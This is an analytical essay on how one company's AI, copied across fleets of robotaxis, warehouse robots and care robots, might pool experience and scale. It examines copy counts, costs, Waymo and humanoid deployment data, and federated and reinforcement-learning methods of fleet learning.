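# Mass copying and rapid deployment of a company's learning AI, and the coercion it could bring

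## The scenario and its working parts

In the mass-copying scenario, one company trains an AI, installs it in thousands of machines across several trades, and uses data from their work to improve the system they all share. The machines might be taxis, warehouse robots, or robots that help care for old and disabled people. A better system wins more customers, so the company puts more machines to work and collects more data to improve the system further. If that cycle ran for long enough, households, firms and governments would face a supplier that few rivals could match.

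Writers on AI have argued for separate steps in this chain since the 1990s, but no single writer appears to have argued for the whole chain. Joining the steps is an inference that needs its own defence. The chain ends in coercion, which usually means getting someone to act by a threat that makes refusing unacceptable. Later sections cover both pressure from circumstances alone and deliberate threats by owners or states.

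### Weights, copies and learning in use

The systems in question are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering command, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In one common method, a program shows the network a recorded road scene, compares the network's steering angle with the human driver's, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can steer through scenes that were not in the recordings. Programmers write only the learning procedure, and the network acquires the skill through training. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, says in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that the finished system has extracted its structure from data and that its makers do not know exactly how it will work.

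At the end of training, the company owns a file of weights. Running that file to do work is called inference, and each running instance is a copy, whether in a data centre or in the boot of a taxi. Most copies in commercial use today are frozen models, meaning that their weights do not change while they work. If a taxi running a frozen model misjudges a junction, it will keep misjudging it in the same conditions until the company sends out new weights. One advantage of freezing, Hinton notes, is that one can measure, say, racial bias in a model's parole decisions, whereas people change their behaviour when they notice that someone is testing them.

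A human care worker, by contrast, may need years to learn how to lift a frail man without frightening him. She can teach a younger colleague only by showing her, and the colleague must then practise the skill herself. Whatever the care worker has not passed on is lost when she dies. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) attributes the difference to hardware. A system that learns by exploiting the quirks of its own physical parts, as a brain does, loses its knowledge when those parts fail. Digital computers need more energy and precise manufacture, but they can run exactly the same model on any number of machines, so the knowledge survives the failure of any one machine.

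According to *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), a child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or three decades to become capable of productive work. Raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 on average over 18 years. A digital mind can be copied very quickly, at no cost beyond access to the hardware that runs it. For a robot, that hardware is a large exception, because it includes arms, motors and batteries that somebody has to build.

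Copying a system spreads only what it already has. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues define continual learning as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. For a machine at work, this means updating its weights from experience in use without losing earlier skills, which is difficult because new training tends to overwrite old. A company can partly avoid the problem by collecting recordings from copies whose weights stay fixed, retraining the system centrally and sending out the updated weights. Both methods are forms of fleet learning, which uses experience from many machines to improve one shared system. The fleet is all the machines that run versions of one company's system.

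### How the idea developed

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would follow if engineers could copy human minds into computers. He expected the copies to multiply quickly and wages to fall, even as total wealth rose. In 2012, Sotala also discussed copying and added the transfer of skills. If a skill comes as a self-contained module, one mind can master it and pass it to all the others. He noted that copying needs enough hardware and that sharing skills needs minds that are easy to understand and modify, but he left open how far either condition would hold.

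Sotala and Valpola (2012) observed that earlier work had mostly treated copied minds as separate once they existed, with no special way to pass new information to each other, and proposed minds that merge. Nick Bostrom gave a more everyday example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. He imagined a billion copies of one program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour. He added that direct transfer needs a standard memory format, so two machine minds picked at random could not simply swap memories. A company that copies a single file easily meets this condition at the start, but may stop meeting it if its taxis and care robots then train separately for long.

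All of this concerned imaginary minds, but Hinton's 2023 abstract applied the argument to systems that people were already using. Hinton wrote that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. He gave this as the reason chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. This is good evidence that pooling works among copies that train side by side in a data centre, but weaker evidence about a robot that picks up habits in a stranger's kitchen, where nobody has selected or checked the data beforehand.

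A smaller literature covers robots. According to *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (2024), a maker could spread the cost of training by copying robots that had already learned, and could start later generations from the models of working robots. *Robot World's Hidden Prize*, a short undated piece, comes closest to the present scenario in its choice of sectors. It discusses robots in homes, vehicles and care settings, whose filtered experience could improve a central system far beyond what internet text allows. The proposal depends on privacy protections under which the centre should receive distilled updates but no intimate detail from children's lives, except in tightly governed emergencies.

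Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has gone furthest in combining these parts. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, January 2025), he described companies whose workers and managers are all AI copies, under a central model that sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. He was 25 per cent sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

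In June 2025 he addressed the main obstacle in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He wrote that language models do not get better with practice as an employee does. A user can correct one for an hour and get good suggestions by the end, but the model loses what it learned when the session closes. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He argued that once models can learn on the job, their copies could combine what each has learned, and that the result might amount to an intelligence explosion even without further progress in algorithms.

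Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a human, for any white-collar work. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, because AI systems will speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt answered that current systems fall short only in degree, and that their two weaknesses, judging their own work unreliably and learning too little from each example, are both easing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted that the obstacle matters so much to the economy, since people would build around what the models can already do. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sounds more hopeful. More than a year after the June essay, Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era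 of Continual Learning*, still described the technique as yet to come.

### How firm each link is

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in a chain of events requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole chain. The paper is about human extinction and other permanent catastrophes, but the rule applies to any such chain, including the one in this scenario.

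| Link | What has to happen | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A company trains a system that does useful physical work | Established for some tasks, driving among them; conjecture for general care work |
| Copying | The same weights run in many machines | Established |
| Deployment in several sectors | One system works in taxis, warehouses and care | Conjecture at commercial scale |
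| Pooling | Experience from many machines goes into one system | In use within one kind of machine; conjecture across kinds |
| Improvement | The pooled experience makes the system better at its work | Established for retraining between releases; conjecture for continual learning |
| Further deployment | The better system wins more work, which yields more experience | Conjecture as a lasting loop |
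| Response | People and governments must accept, limit or resist the supplier | Conjecture in this form |

The assumption that a model can be widely copied needs little defence, since Patel counts fewer than five prominent base models in the world, serving anything from millions to billions of users at once. The usual example of mobile machines pooling what they learn is Tesla. Patel mentions in his essay on automated firms that its driving model can learn from the driving records of millions of drivers. This example covers only one company, one kind of machine and one task, and Patel mentions it in passing, without measuring how much the records improve the driving.

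Software companies gather experience too. Patel thinks the deals offered to new users of coding products suggest that AI companies already subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions. He says merging every customer's separately updated weights back into the main model may be harder than updating the weights for one customer, though he expects a solution in time. He also expects copies that learn from different experience to become less alike, increasing the variety of AI minds. A company that wants its copies to learn on the spot and also stay alike would have to keep resynchronising them.

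The improvement link depends a good deal on how often the company updates the model's weights. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes companies that build skills into a model before release, such as navigating a web browser or using Excel for financial models. The *AI 2027* contributor who replied to the June essay sketches a gradual departure from that practice, in which developers add another round of training every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. The chain can then run on periodic retraining, without a breakthrough in continual learning. Periodic retraining is slower than learning on the spot, but it leaves time between versions for somebody to test the new weights.

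Further deployment and public response are the least supported parts of the scenario. Even if pooling works, the gains may shrink as the fleet grows. Patel, as quoted by a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, expects the second thousand working copies to add less than the first thousand. A product also doesn't coerce anyone merely by being good. Anyone arguing that the scenario ends in coercion must also show that the alternatives disappear or that someone who controls access uses it as a threat.

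### An invented company

The arithmetic in later sections uses an imaginary firm, Lowfield, with round figures to make the sums easy. Lowfield spent 500 million dollars to train one system, which now runs in 10,000 taxis, 5,000 warehouse robots and 1,000 care robots. All 16,000 machines started from the same file of weights. Divided equally among them, the training bill comes to 31,250 dollars a machine. With ten times as many machines, it would come to 3,125 dollars. Neither figure includes the cost of the vehicles, robots or on-board computers.

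If each machine works ten hours a day, the fleet logs 160,000 machine-hours daily, about as many as a full-time employee works in eighty years. The taxis supply 100,000 of those hours, the warehouse robots 50,000 and the care robots 10,000. An hour of driving may teach the system nothing about helping somebody out of bed, so the daily total could greatly overstate what the care robots gain from belonging to the fleet.

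## How many copies can run and how fast they can spread

Lowfield could copy its weights for almost nothing, but each additional taxi would cost tens of thousands of dollars and could earn nothing until a regulator allowed it on the road and somebody chose to ride in it. The number of working copies therefore depends far less on how fast the file can be transferred than on how many computers and machines exist to run it and whether regulators and customers accept them.

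### Moving the file

Suppose Lowfield's system has a trillion weights, stored in one byte each. The file is a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, of the kind that joins data centres and large offices, carries ten billion bits a second, so the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Every site that has received the file can pass it on, so the hundredth data centre adds little delay. A taxi with a mobile connection of 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours to download the same file, or about 13 minutes for a model a hundredth of the size.

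Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has shown how quickly new software can reach cars already on the road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026. By the end of that day, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions, changed its maps and given all 3,791 affected vehicles an interim update. Because Waymo owns every car, it had no customers to notify first.

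Waymo took much longer to deploy a change to how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. It began sending out the change in mid-September and finished in early November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Sending the files would not take seven weeks, so the company was presumably testing the change or releasing it in stages.

### The cost of one more machine

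The average cost of a machine is F/N + c. F is the cost of training, N is the number of machines that share it, and c is the cost of building one more machine and running it. With Lowfield's training bill of 500 million dollars and a c of 50,000 dollars, an invented figure like the others, the average falls as the fleet grows:

| Machines (N) | Training cost per machine (F/N) | Average cost (F/N + c) | Training as a share of the average |
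|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | $312,500 | $362,500 | 86% |
| 16,000 | $31,250 | $81,250 | 38% |
| 160,000 | $3,125 | $53,125 | 6% |
| 1,600,000 | $313 | $50,313 | 0.6% |

At 1.6 million machines, almost all of Lowfield's cost is for metal, batteries, electricity and labour. Spreading the training bill over so many machines therefore protects Lowfield much better from small rivals than from large ones. A competitor with 160,000 machines and the same training bill would pay only about 2,800 dollars more per machine, a difference of less than 6 per cent. Any bigger advantage would have to come from something else, such as better performance or cheaper factories.

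The formula treats training as a single payment, but a system that keeps learning needs retraining. If Lowfield spent another 500 million dollars every year, each of its 16,000 machines would have to earn 31,250 dollars a year to cover that bill, and fleet size would matter for longer. Patel sees large economies of scale in training for the same reason. As practical evidence, he notes that AI companies' revenues have so far grown faster than their computing.

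Waymo's robotaxis show how much belongs in c. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses data that Waymo files with the California Public Utilities Commission. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per hundred rides. The rate was 4.9 times per thousand miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for human help grew in proportion to the miles driven. The cars also drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a rider, up from 41.1 per cent. Copying the software does not reduce the electricity, tyres and staff time that those miles use.

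Alphabet reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which also sells internet connections, so outsiders cannot work out what one Waymo taxi costs. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), the division took in 372 million dollars in the third quarter of 2026 and lost 2.05 billion, compared with a loss of 1.43 billion a year earlier. To expand its service, Waymo raised 16 billion dollars from investors in February and borrowed 5 billion in October. It would need little of that 21 billion if its main expense were copying software.

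### Why a car runs a smaller model

A taxi that relied on a data centre for steering and braking could do neither when the connection dropped. Even a good connection adds delay. At 108 kilometres an hour a car covers 30 metres every second, so it travels six metres during a delay of a fifth of a second. A self-driving car therefore carries its own computer, which has to fit in the vehicle, run off its battery and stay cool in summer.

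Memory speed is usually the tightest constraint on that computer. A network that uses all its weights for every decision must read all of them from memory each time. With a trillion one-byte weights and ten decisions a second, the chip would have to read ten terabytes a second, which is faster than any computer a company would normally put in a car can manage. Ten billion weights would require 100 gigabytes a second, which a good vehicle computer can handle.

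Engineers often produce the smaller model by distillation. They run the large model, called the teacher, on many scenes and record its outputs, then train a small model, the student, to reproduce them. Suppose that at one junction the teacher assigns a probability of 70 per cent to braking, 25 per cent to slowing down and 5 per cent to carrying on. The student learns from all three numbers, whereas a recording of a human driver would show only that the driver braked. The extra information lets the small model recover much of the large one's skill, though seldom all of it. The losses may be worst in rare situations, where the student has seen few examples.

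Lowfield's taxis would then run exact copies of one student model, and its care robots would need a different one because they have different sensors and motors. The company calls this one system, but it would consist of one large teacher model and several small students. A robot could also handle balance and braking on board and send less urgent problems, such as an unusual spoken request, to the large model in a data centre. The number of useful robots would then depend partly on how many copies of the large model the company can run at once.

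### How many copies the training hardware could run

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an advanced AI system could run, in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy, so when training ends, its maker already owns enough hardware to run a very large number of copies.

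Karnofsky's figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

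Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point. The copies could do paid work, and their owner could spend the earnings on more hardware. They could also research ways to run AI with less computing power, so the same hardware could run more copies. He expects companies to use the copies throughout the economy, perhaps including in large numbers of cars and robots.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing is used for training and how much each copy needs to run. Karnofsky assumes ten times the training computing that Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036, and a tenth of the report's central estimate for running a copy. If developers somehow reached human-level AI with only the expected computing, and each copy needed as much as the central estimate, the count would drop to about 3 million. Karnofsky replies that a later arrival date would raise the number, because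 training runs would be larger by then. A plausible range therefore spans at least a factor of a hundred.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a similar estimate for a much nearer date. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which fits the size he expects computing clusters to reach by about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million of them would do as much as 10 to 100 million people. This brings his estimate closer to Karnofsky's than the number of copies alone suggests. He adds that the response time of the physical world may hold the copies back. For example, software that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would not make a taxi ride across town a hundred times shorter.

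One objection to Karnofsky's calculation is that the hardware has other uses. A company that fills its training cluster with working copies cannot train a successor there, and its rivals will be training theirs. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for help with the essay, says developers can use extra computing power to train larger systems as well as to run more instances.

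It is also hard to employ 300 million new workers at once. Somebody has to decide what they should do, check their results and turn those results into products. A new drug still needs clinical trials, and a new machine still needs a factory. Work made up of many independent tasks, such as writing software, could absorb extra copies far sooner than work that has to wait for an experiment or official approval.

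The most relevant objection for Lowfield is that Karnofsky's estimate covers only workers who, in effect, sit at a computer. It supports the claim that one company could soon run more office workers than any employer in history. It doesn't support expecting 300 million taxis, because the hardware used to train a model doesn't include vehicles or robotic arms.

### Why individually updated copies cost more to serve

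Karnofsky's estimate counts only arithmetic operations. A chip also has to fetch the weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic when the chip serves a single user. Operators reduce this time per user by batching requests, so that the chip fetches the weights once and applies them to many users' requests together. If fetching takes a quarter of a second, a single user occupies the hardware for that long to get one small piece of output, but in a batch of 2,500 users, each user's share is a ten-thousandth of a second. The real saving is usually smaller, because every request also needs some arithmetic and memory of its own.

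Batching works only if everybody in the batch uses the same weights. Patel estimates that hardware running DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model that uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, reaches full efficiency only above roughly 2,400 simultaneous streams of text. Someone with a personally updated model would be a batch of one, and might use a hundred or more times as much computing for the same output. Most individuals could not afford that, but a large company could afford a model that has learned its business, because it could fill a batch with requests from its own staff and software.

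The penalty depends on where the learning is stored. Engineers can sometimes put it in an adapter, a small extra set of numbers that works alongside the shared weights. The chip can then batch customers' requests through the shared weights and apply each customer's adapter separately, with modest overhead. Patel's warning applies if adapters are too small to hold what a model learns on the job, which is still unknown.

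Machines that carry their own computers are a partial exception. A taxi's chip serves only that taxi, so it processes a batch of one whether or not its weights match other taxis' weights. Letting the weights drift apart would add little to the cost of onboard inference, but would make testing and repair much harder. In a data centre, running 16,000 separately updated models would lose most of the benefit of batching. Lowfield therefore has a strong financial reason to keep the large model identical for everyone, and a weaker one to keep the students identical.

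### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's history shows how fast a fleet can grow when the software already works. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, which is a doubling every six or seven months. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) reports 250,000 rides a week and more than 1,500 cars in May 2025.

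The fleet's growth has slowed recently. Recall documents listed 3,791 vehicles in April 2026 and, according to AutoSpies, 4,488 in November. The fleet roughly tripled in the 18 months after May 2025, but grew only 18 per cent in the last seven of those months. Recall counts cover every vehicle with the affected software, so they may exceed the number that carry passengers on a given day.

Waymo's weekly rides per car appear to have stayed fairly steady. In May 2025 each car gave about 167 rides a week. Liberal.gr puts the fleet at around 3,000 in early 2026, which also works out to 167. For September 2026, Hubbard reports 1,528,823 rides in California, or about 357,000 a week. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites a Bloomberg count of at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which gives about 170 rides per car. These fleet counts are rounded, so the close match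 is partly luck. Still, Waymo seems to have gained rides almost entirely by adding cars, even though it kept improving the software.

Herger estimates that Waymo's whole fleet gives about 4 million rides a month. The estimate starts from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, but state data show a monthly average of under 1.3 million for all of California in July and August. At 170 rides per car per week, the 3,800 cars in Bloomberg's count would give around 650,000 rides a week, or 2.8 million a month. Uber provides more than a million passenger trips an hour, according to Liberal.gr, so it matches Waymo's weekly total in well under an hour.

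Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, is comparable in scale to Waymo. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first three months of the year, about 250,000 a week and up more than 120 per cent from a year earlier. By October the service operated in 30 cities, and it drove some 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter (Baidu's third-quarter results, 2026). Waymo drove about 54 million kilometres in California alone in the same quarter.

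Apollo Go and Waymo both have to get permission in each place they operate. Apollo Go had given more than 22 million rides by April 2026, but it began testing in London that July in a single borough, with a safety operator in every car. It hopes to carry the public there from 2027, if regulators agree. In August 2026, California approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory, to 18 counties.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in the spring and did not return to them until the end of July. Hubbard links a summer dip in its California rides to that pause. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company then halted freeway driving across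 the United States. Every car in the fleet became less useful in the same week, though the number of cars stayed the same.

Approval is harder to define for a system that keeps learning, because a regulator who tests one version of the weights learns less about the version running a month later. Patel suggests inspecting the developers of such systems monthly or quarterly instead of checking them once before release. Frequent inspections would let the copies keep running as they learn, but the company could still change their weights many times between visits.

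Demand may also be a limit. Waymo's miles in California rose by 18 per cent in the third quarter, while its rides fell by 3 per cent. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including that the fleet grew faster than demand and that cars were driving around new districts before the service opened there. The published data are not enough to tell which reason matters most.

### Humanoid robots

Robotaxis are adapted cars, and factories already make cars by the million. No industry of that size makes robots with arms. The best-documented kind is the roughly human-shaped humanoid, though warehouse and care robots can take other forms. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted 16,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). The firm's more recent figures, reported in the Chinese technology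 site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), show that makers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year.

Few of these robots do the kind of work that Lowfield's do. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent of them went into entertainment, research, education and training-data collection, according to Counterpoint figures in 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). Another 19 per cent guided visitors or helped shoppers, 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehousing. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. Agibot, the largest maker, expected to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year.

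Some deployments are closer to ordinary labour. A project by the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from trials to daily work in pharmacies, where a robot must handle changing stock around the clock. Counterpoint still describes the robots in factories and warehouses as proofs of concept, however, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. The firm had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of the humanoids installed in 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing together took 18 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the mix of customers would have to change very quickly for that forecast to hold.

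The totals are uncertain as well. A Chinese industry body claims that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint counted 22,000 worldwide. They probably define "humanoid" or "shipment" differently. Either way, the yearly total is in the tens of thousands.

The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2026. If output doubled every year from 50,000, it would take 11 years, until 2037, to reach 100 million a year (50,000 × 2¹¹ is 102.4 million), which is roughly the number of vehicles the world now builds annually. It would take seven years if output kept tripling, as it has in 2026, and nineteen if it grew by 50 per cent a year. In every case, the suppliers of motors, gearboxes and batteries would have to expand too.

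### The dispute over speed

On one influential view, factories are only part of the delay. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, building applications and adopting them, and expect each to move at its own pace. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the method, and the AI code editor is the product. Individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and the last stage, adaptation, might bring extremely personalised software.

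Narayanan stresses that a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it is useful. He cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, although that figure predates the far stronger systems of 2026. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists the main causes of delay as building products, changing how organisations work, and dealing with regulation.

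Patel rejected this explanation in his December 2025 essay on AI progress. He argued that an AI with the abilities of a human employee would spread very quickly because it would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's internal documents in minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. Companies routinely hire people whose quality they can't fully observe, whereas they would already know how well another copy of a proven model works. Patel concluded that firms have been slow to take on AI workers mainly because the models still lack abilities the jobs require.

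The disagreement is therefore about why adoption is slow. If Patel is right, adoption should speed up sharply once AI gains the abilities it lacks, of which he cares most about learning on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the delay to remain even then.

Software developers face few practical obstacles to switching models, so their behaviour is a test of how fast a new model can spread. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that gives programs access to models from many developers. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports, from the gateway's November 2026 data, that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch. Vercel puts a model's half-life at about six weeks. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, drew more spending than any other model in October, just over 14 per cent of the total. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*,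 an earlier edition of the data, found that high-volume users spread their work over more than 30 models on average and showed no loyalty to particular laboratories.

These figures support Patel on one narrow point, that many customers switch to a better model within weeks when switching means changing a setting. But the developers in Vercel's data had already built products that run on AI and chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so they had completed the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. Customers also do not always want the strongest model. Tunguz (2026), in *Model Release Exhaustion*, finds that 84 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a similar gateway, comes from models below the state of the art. The six most popular deliver about 77 per cent of the best available performance, at 2.5 per cent of the price of Claude Fable 5.

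Developers sometimes delay a model's release themselves. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. He expects competition to shorten such gaps once models learn mainly from use, because a company that waits four months gives up four months of experience.

Waymo is a better guide to physical machines, because it has had a working driverless product throughout its growth. Uber's 13.5 billion trips in 2025 come to about 260 million a week, about 520 times Waymo's weekly figure for March 2026. If Waymo's rides kept doubling every six or seven months, they would match Uber's total in about five years. If they grew only as fast as its fleet has since April, that would take more than twenty years. Waymo's record therefore offers support to both sides. The slower rate may reflect a pause before new car models arrive,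 and the faster one started from a very small base.

Replacing the software in machines already in use is much faster than adding machines, and a fleet owner has more control over the timing than Vercel does. Vercel's customers each decide when to change models, while Waymo decided for all 3,791 cars in one day. A company that took a decade to install a million robots in warehouses and homes could likewise change how they all behave in an afternoon. The new weights could give a robot any skill that its body already allows, though they could not make a reception robot strong enough to lift a patient.

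## How copies pool what they learn

An update can reach every robot in an afternoon, but it can contain only what the company has collected and combined. Suppose one of Lowfield's care robots finds a good way to help a resident with a stiff shoulder into a cardigan. The other 999 don't benefit until the company collects some trace of that experience, combines it with what the other robots have learned, and sends the result back in a form they can use. Engineers have five main ways to do this.

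| Method | What leaves the machine | What the company computes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central retraining | Recordings of work | New weights, from old and new recordings together | New weights |
| Federated averaging | Weights that the machine or its site has updated | An average of all the sites' weights | The averaged weights |
| Reinforcement learning from deployment | Recordings, each with a result | An estimate of which actions helped, then new weights | New weights |
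| Merging | Weights after long separate training | A combination of the separate changes | One merged model |
| Shared notes | Text | A searchable store | The relevant notes, with the weights unchanged |

### Recordings and averages

Central retraining is the simplest method, but the recordings are large. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that packed phones into boxes for a day. A typical attempt took two to three minutes and produced 1.58 gigabytes of data. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, which would come to about 15.5 terabytes if most attempts were that size. At the same rate, Lowfield's 160,000 machine-hours a day would produce about 3,800 terabytes, and each day's recordings would take about five weeks to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Lowfield would have to compress its recordings heavily or upload only selected moments,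 such as near misses.

This process takes hours or days because it involves uploading, retraining, testing and downloading. *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids* (Shimabukuro, 2026), which relies mainly on press reports, found no published evidence that any company synchronises its robots' weights in real time. Executives still tend to describe the process as immediate. Brett Adcock, who runs the humanoid maker Figure AI, said in June 2025 that his robots would improve every day and share what they learned with the fleet.

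Some recordings cannot leave the site at all. According to *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026), regulation, contracts and commercial sensitivity keep patient records and transaction histories inside the organisations that collected them. Federated learning gets round this by moving weights instead of records. In its standard form, federated averaging, a central server sends the same weights to every site. Each site trains them on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results by this rule:

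new weight = sum over all sites of (site's examples ÷ total examples) × site's weight

Suppose a care home with 300 examples returns a value of 1.0 for some weight, and another with 100 examples returns 2.0. The new value is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.25. The server does the same for every weight in the network, sends the averages out and begins another round.

If each site makes one small correction before reporting back, the average of those corrections equals the one that central training on all the data would have made. After many local corrections the match is only approximate, because each site's copy has moved towards an answer that suits its own data. Copies in one data centre can average after every step, but robots on slow connections would have to average less often and accept some drift towards their own data.

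Averaging also works only if each weight has the same function in every copy, so Lowfield could not average its taxis' weights with those of its care robots, which run a different model.

### Learning from results

A robot that only imitates recordings of good work will struggle to do better than the people who made them. Reinforcement learning also uses results. The system tries something, receives a score, and shifts its weights towards actions that did better than expected. Robots often receive only a single score, for success or failure, after several minutes, so it is hard to work out which movements contributed to the result.

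The American company Physical Intelligence described its solution, RECAP, in *π∗0.6* (2025). RECAP trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *ExToken* (2026) summarises the steps. A second network, the value function, learns from the recordings to estimate how well an attempt is going. If it estimates the chance of success at 50 per cent before a grasp and 80 per cent after, the grasp has an advantage of 30 percentage points and is labelled good. The robot's model then trains on both good and bad moments, with the label as an extra input, and learns to produce the kind of action that goes with a good label.

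The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that RECAP raised success at folding laundry from 60 per cent to over 90. This figure is weak evidence, because the review also claims that the method discards failed attempts, which contradicts the account in *ExToken*.

Researchers at the humanoid maker Agibot and their partners ran a fuller test of learning across a fleet. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), they trained one model on 16 robots doing eight tasks. Four robots restocked shelves, freezers and coolers. Three robots worked on each of four longer tasks: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Each robot uploaded every finished attempt, including any stretch in which a person had taken over to correct it. The central trainer mixed these attempts with older recordings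 and sent out new weights every 50 training steps. In four hours the fleet gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience.

The final model averaged 0.95 across all eight tasks. On the four long ones it scored 0.91, against 0.68 for a model that had only imitated demonstrations. The same method without the four hours of fleet experience scored 0.79, so those hours account for about half of the gain. Human judges gave each step of a long task 1, 0.5 or 0, so these long-task scores are not success rates. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with RECAP, which scored 0.77, but they used their own version of RECAP.

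*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes an attempt to train robots without human corrections. Operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table, but never showed a robot what to do. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of observations from just before the end and searched other robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more often on those moments.

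Success at packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. In a smaller test with 16 robots, switching off the search cut success from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent, so most of the benefit there came from choosing the right experience. Training with only eight robots made performance worse on two of the five tasks. The researchers suspect that eight robots had not collected successes to match every kind of failure.

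The robots in that test did not wait for one another. Their typical attempts took from 0.6 to 4.2 minutes, and 22 of the 96 robots broke down or lost contact. The researchers calculated that a system that waited for every robot before each update would have collected a third as many attempts.

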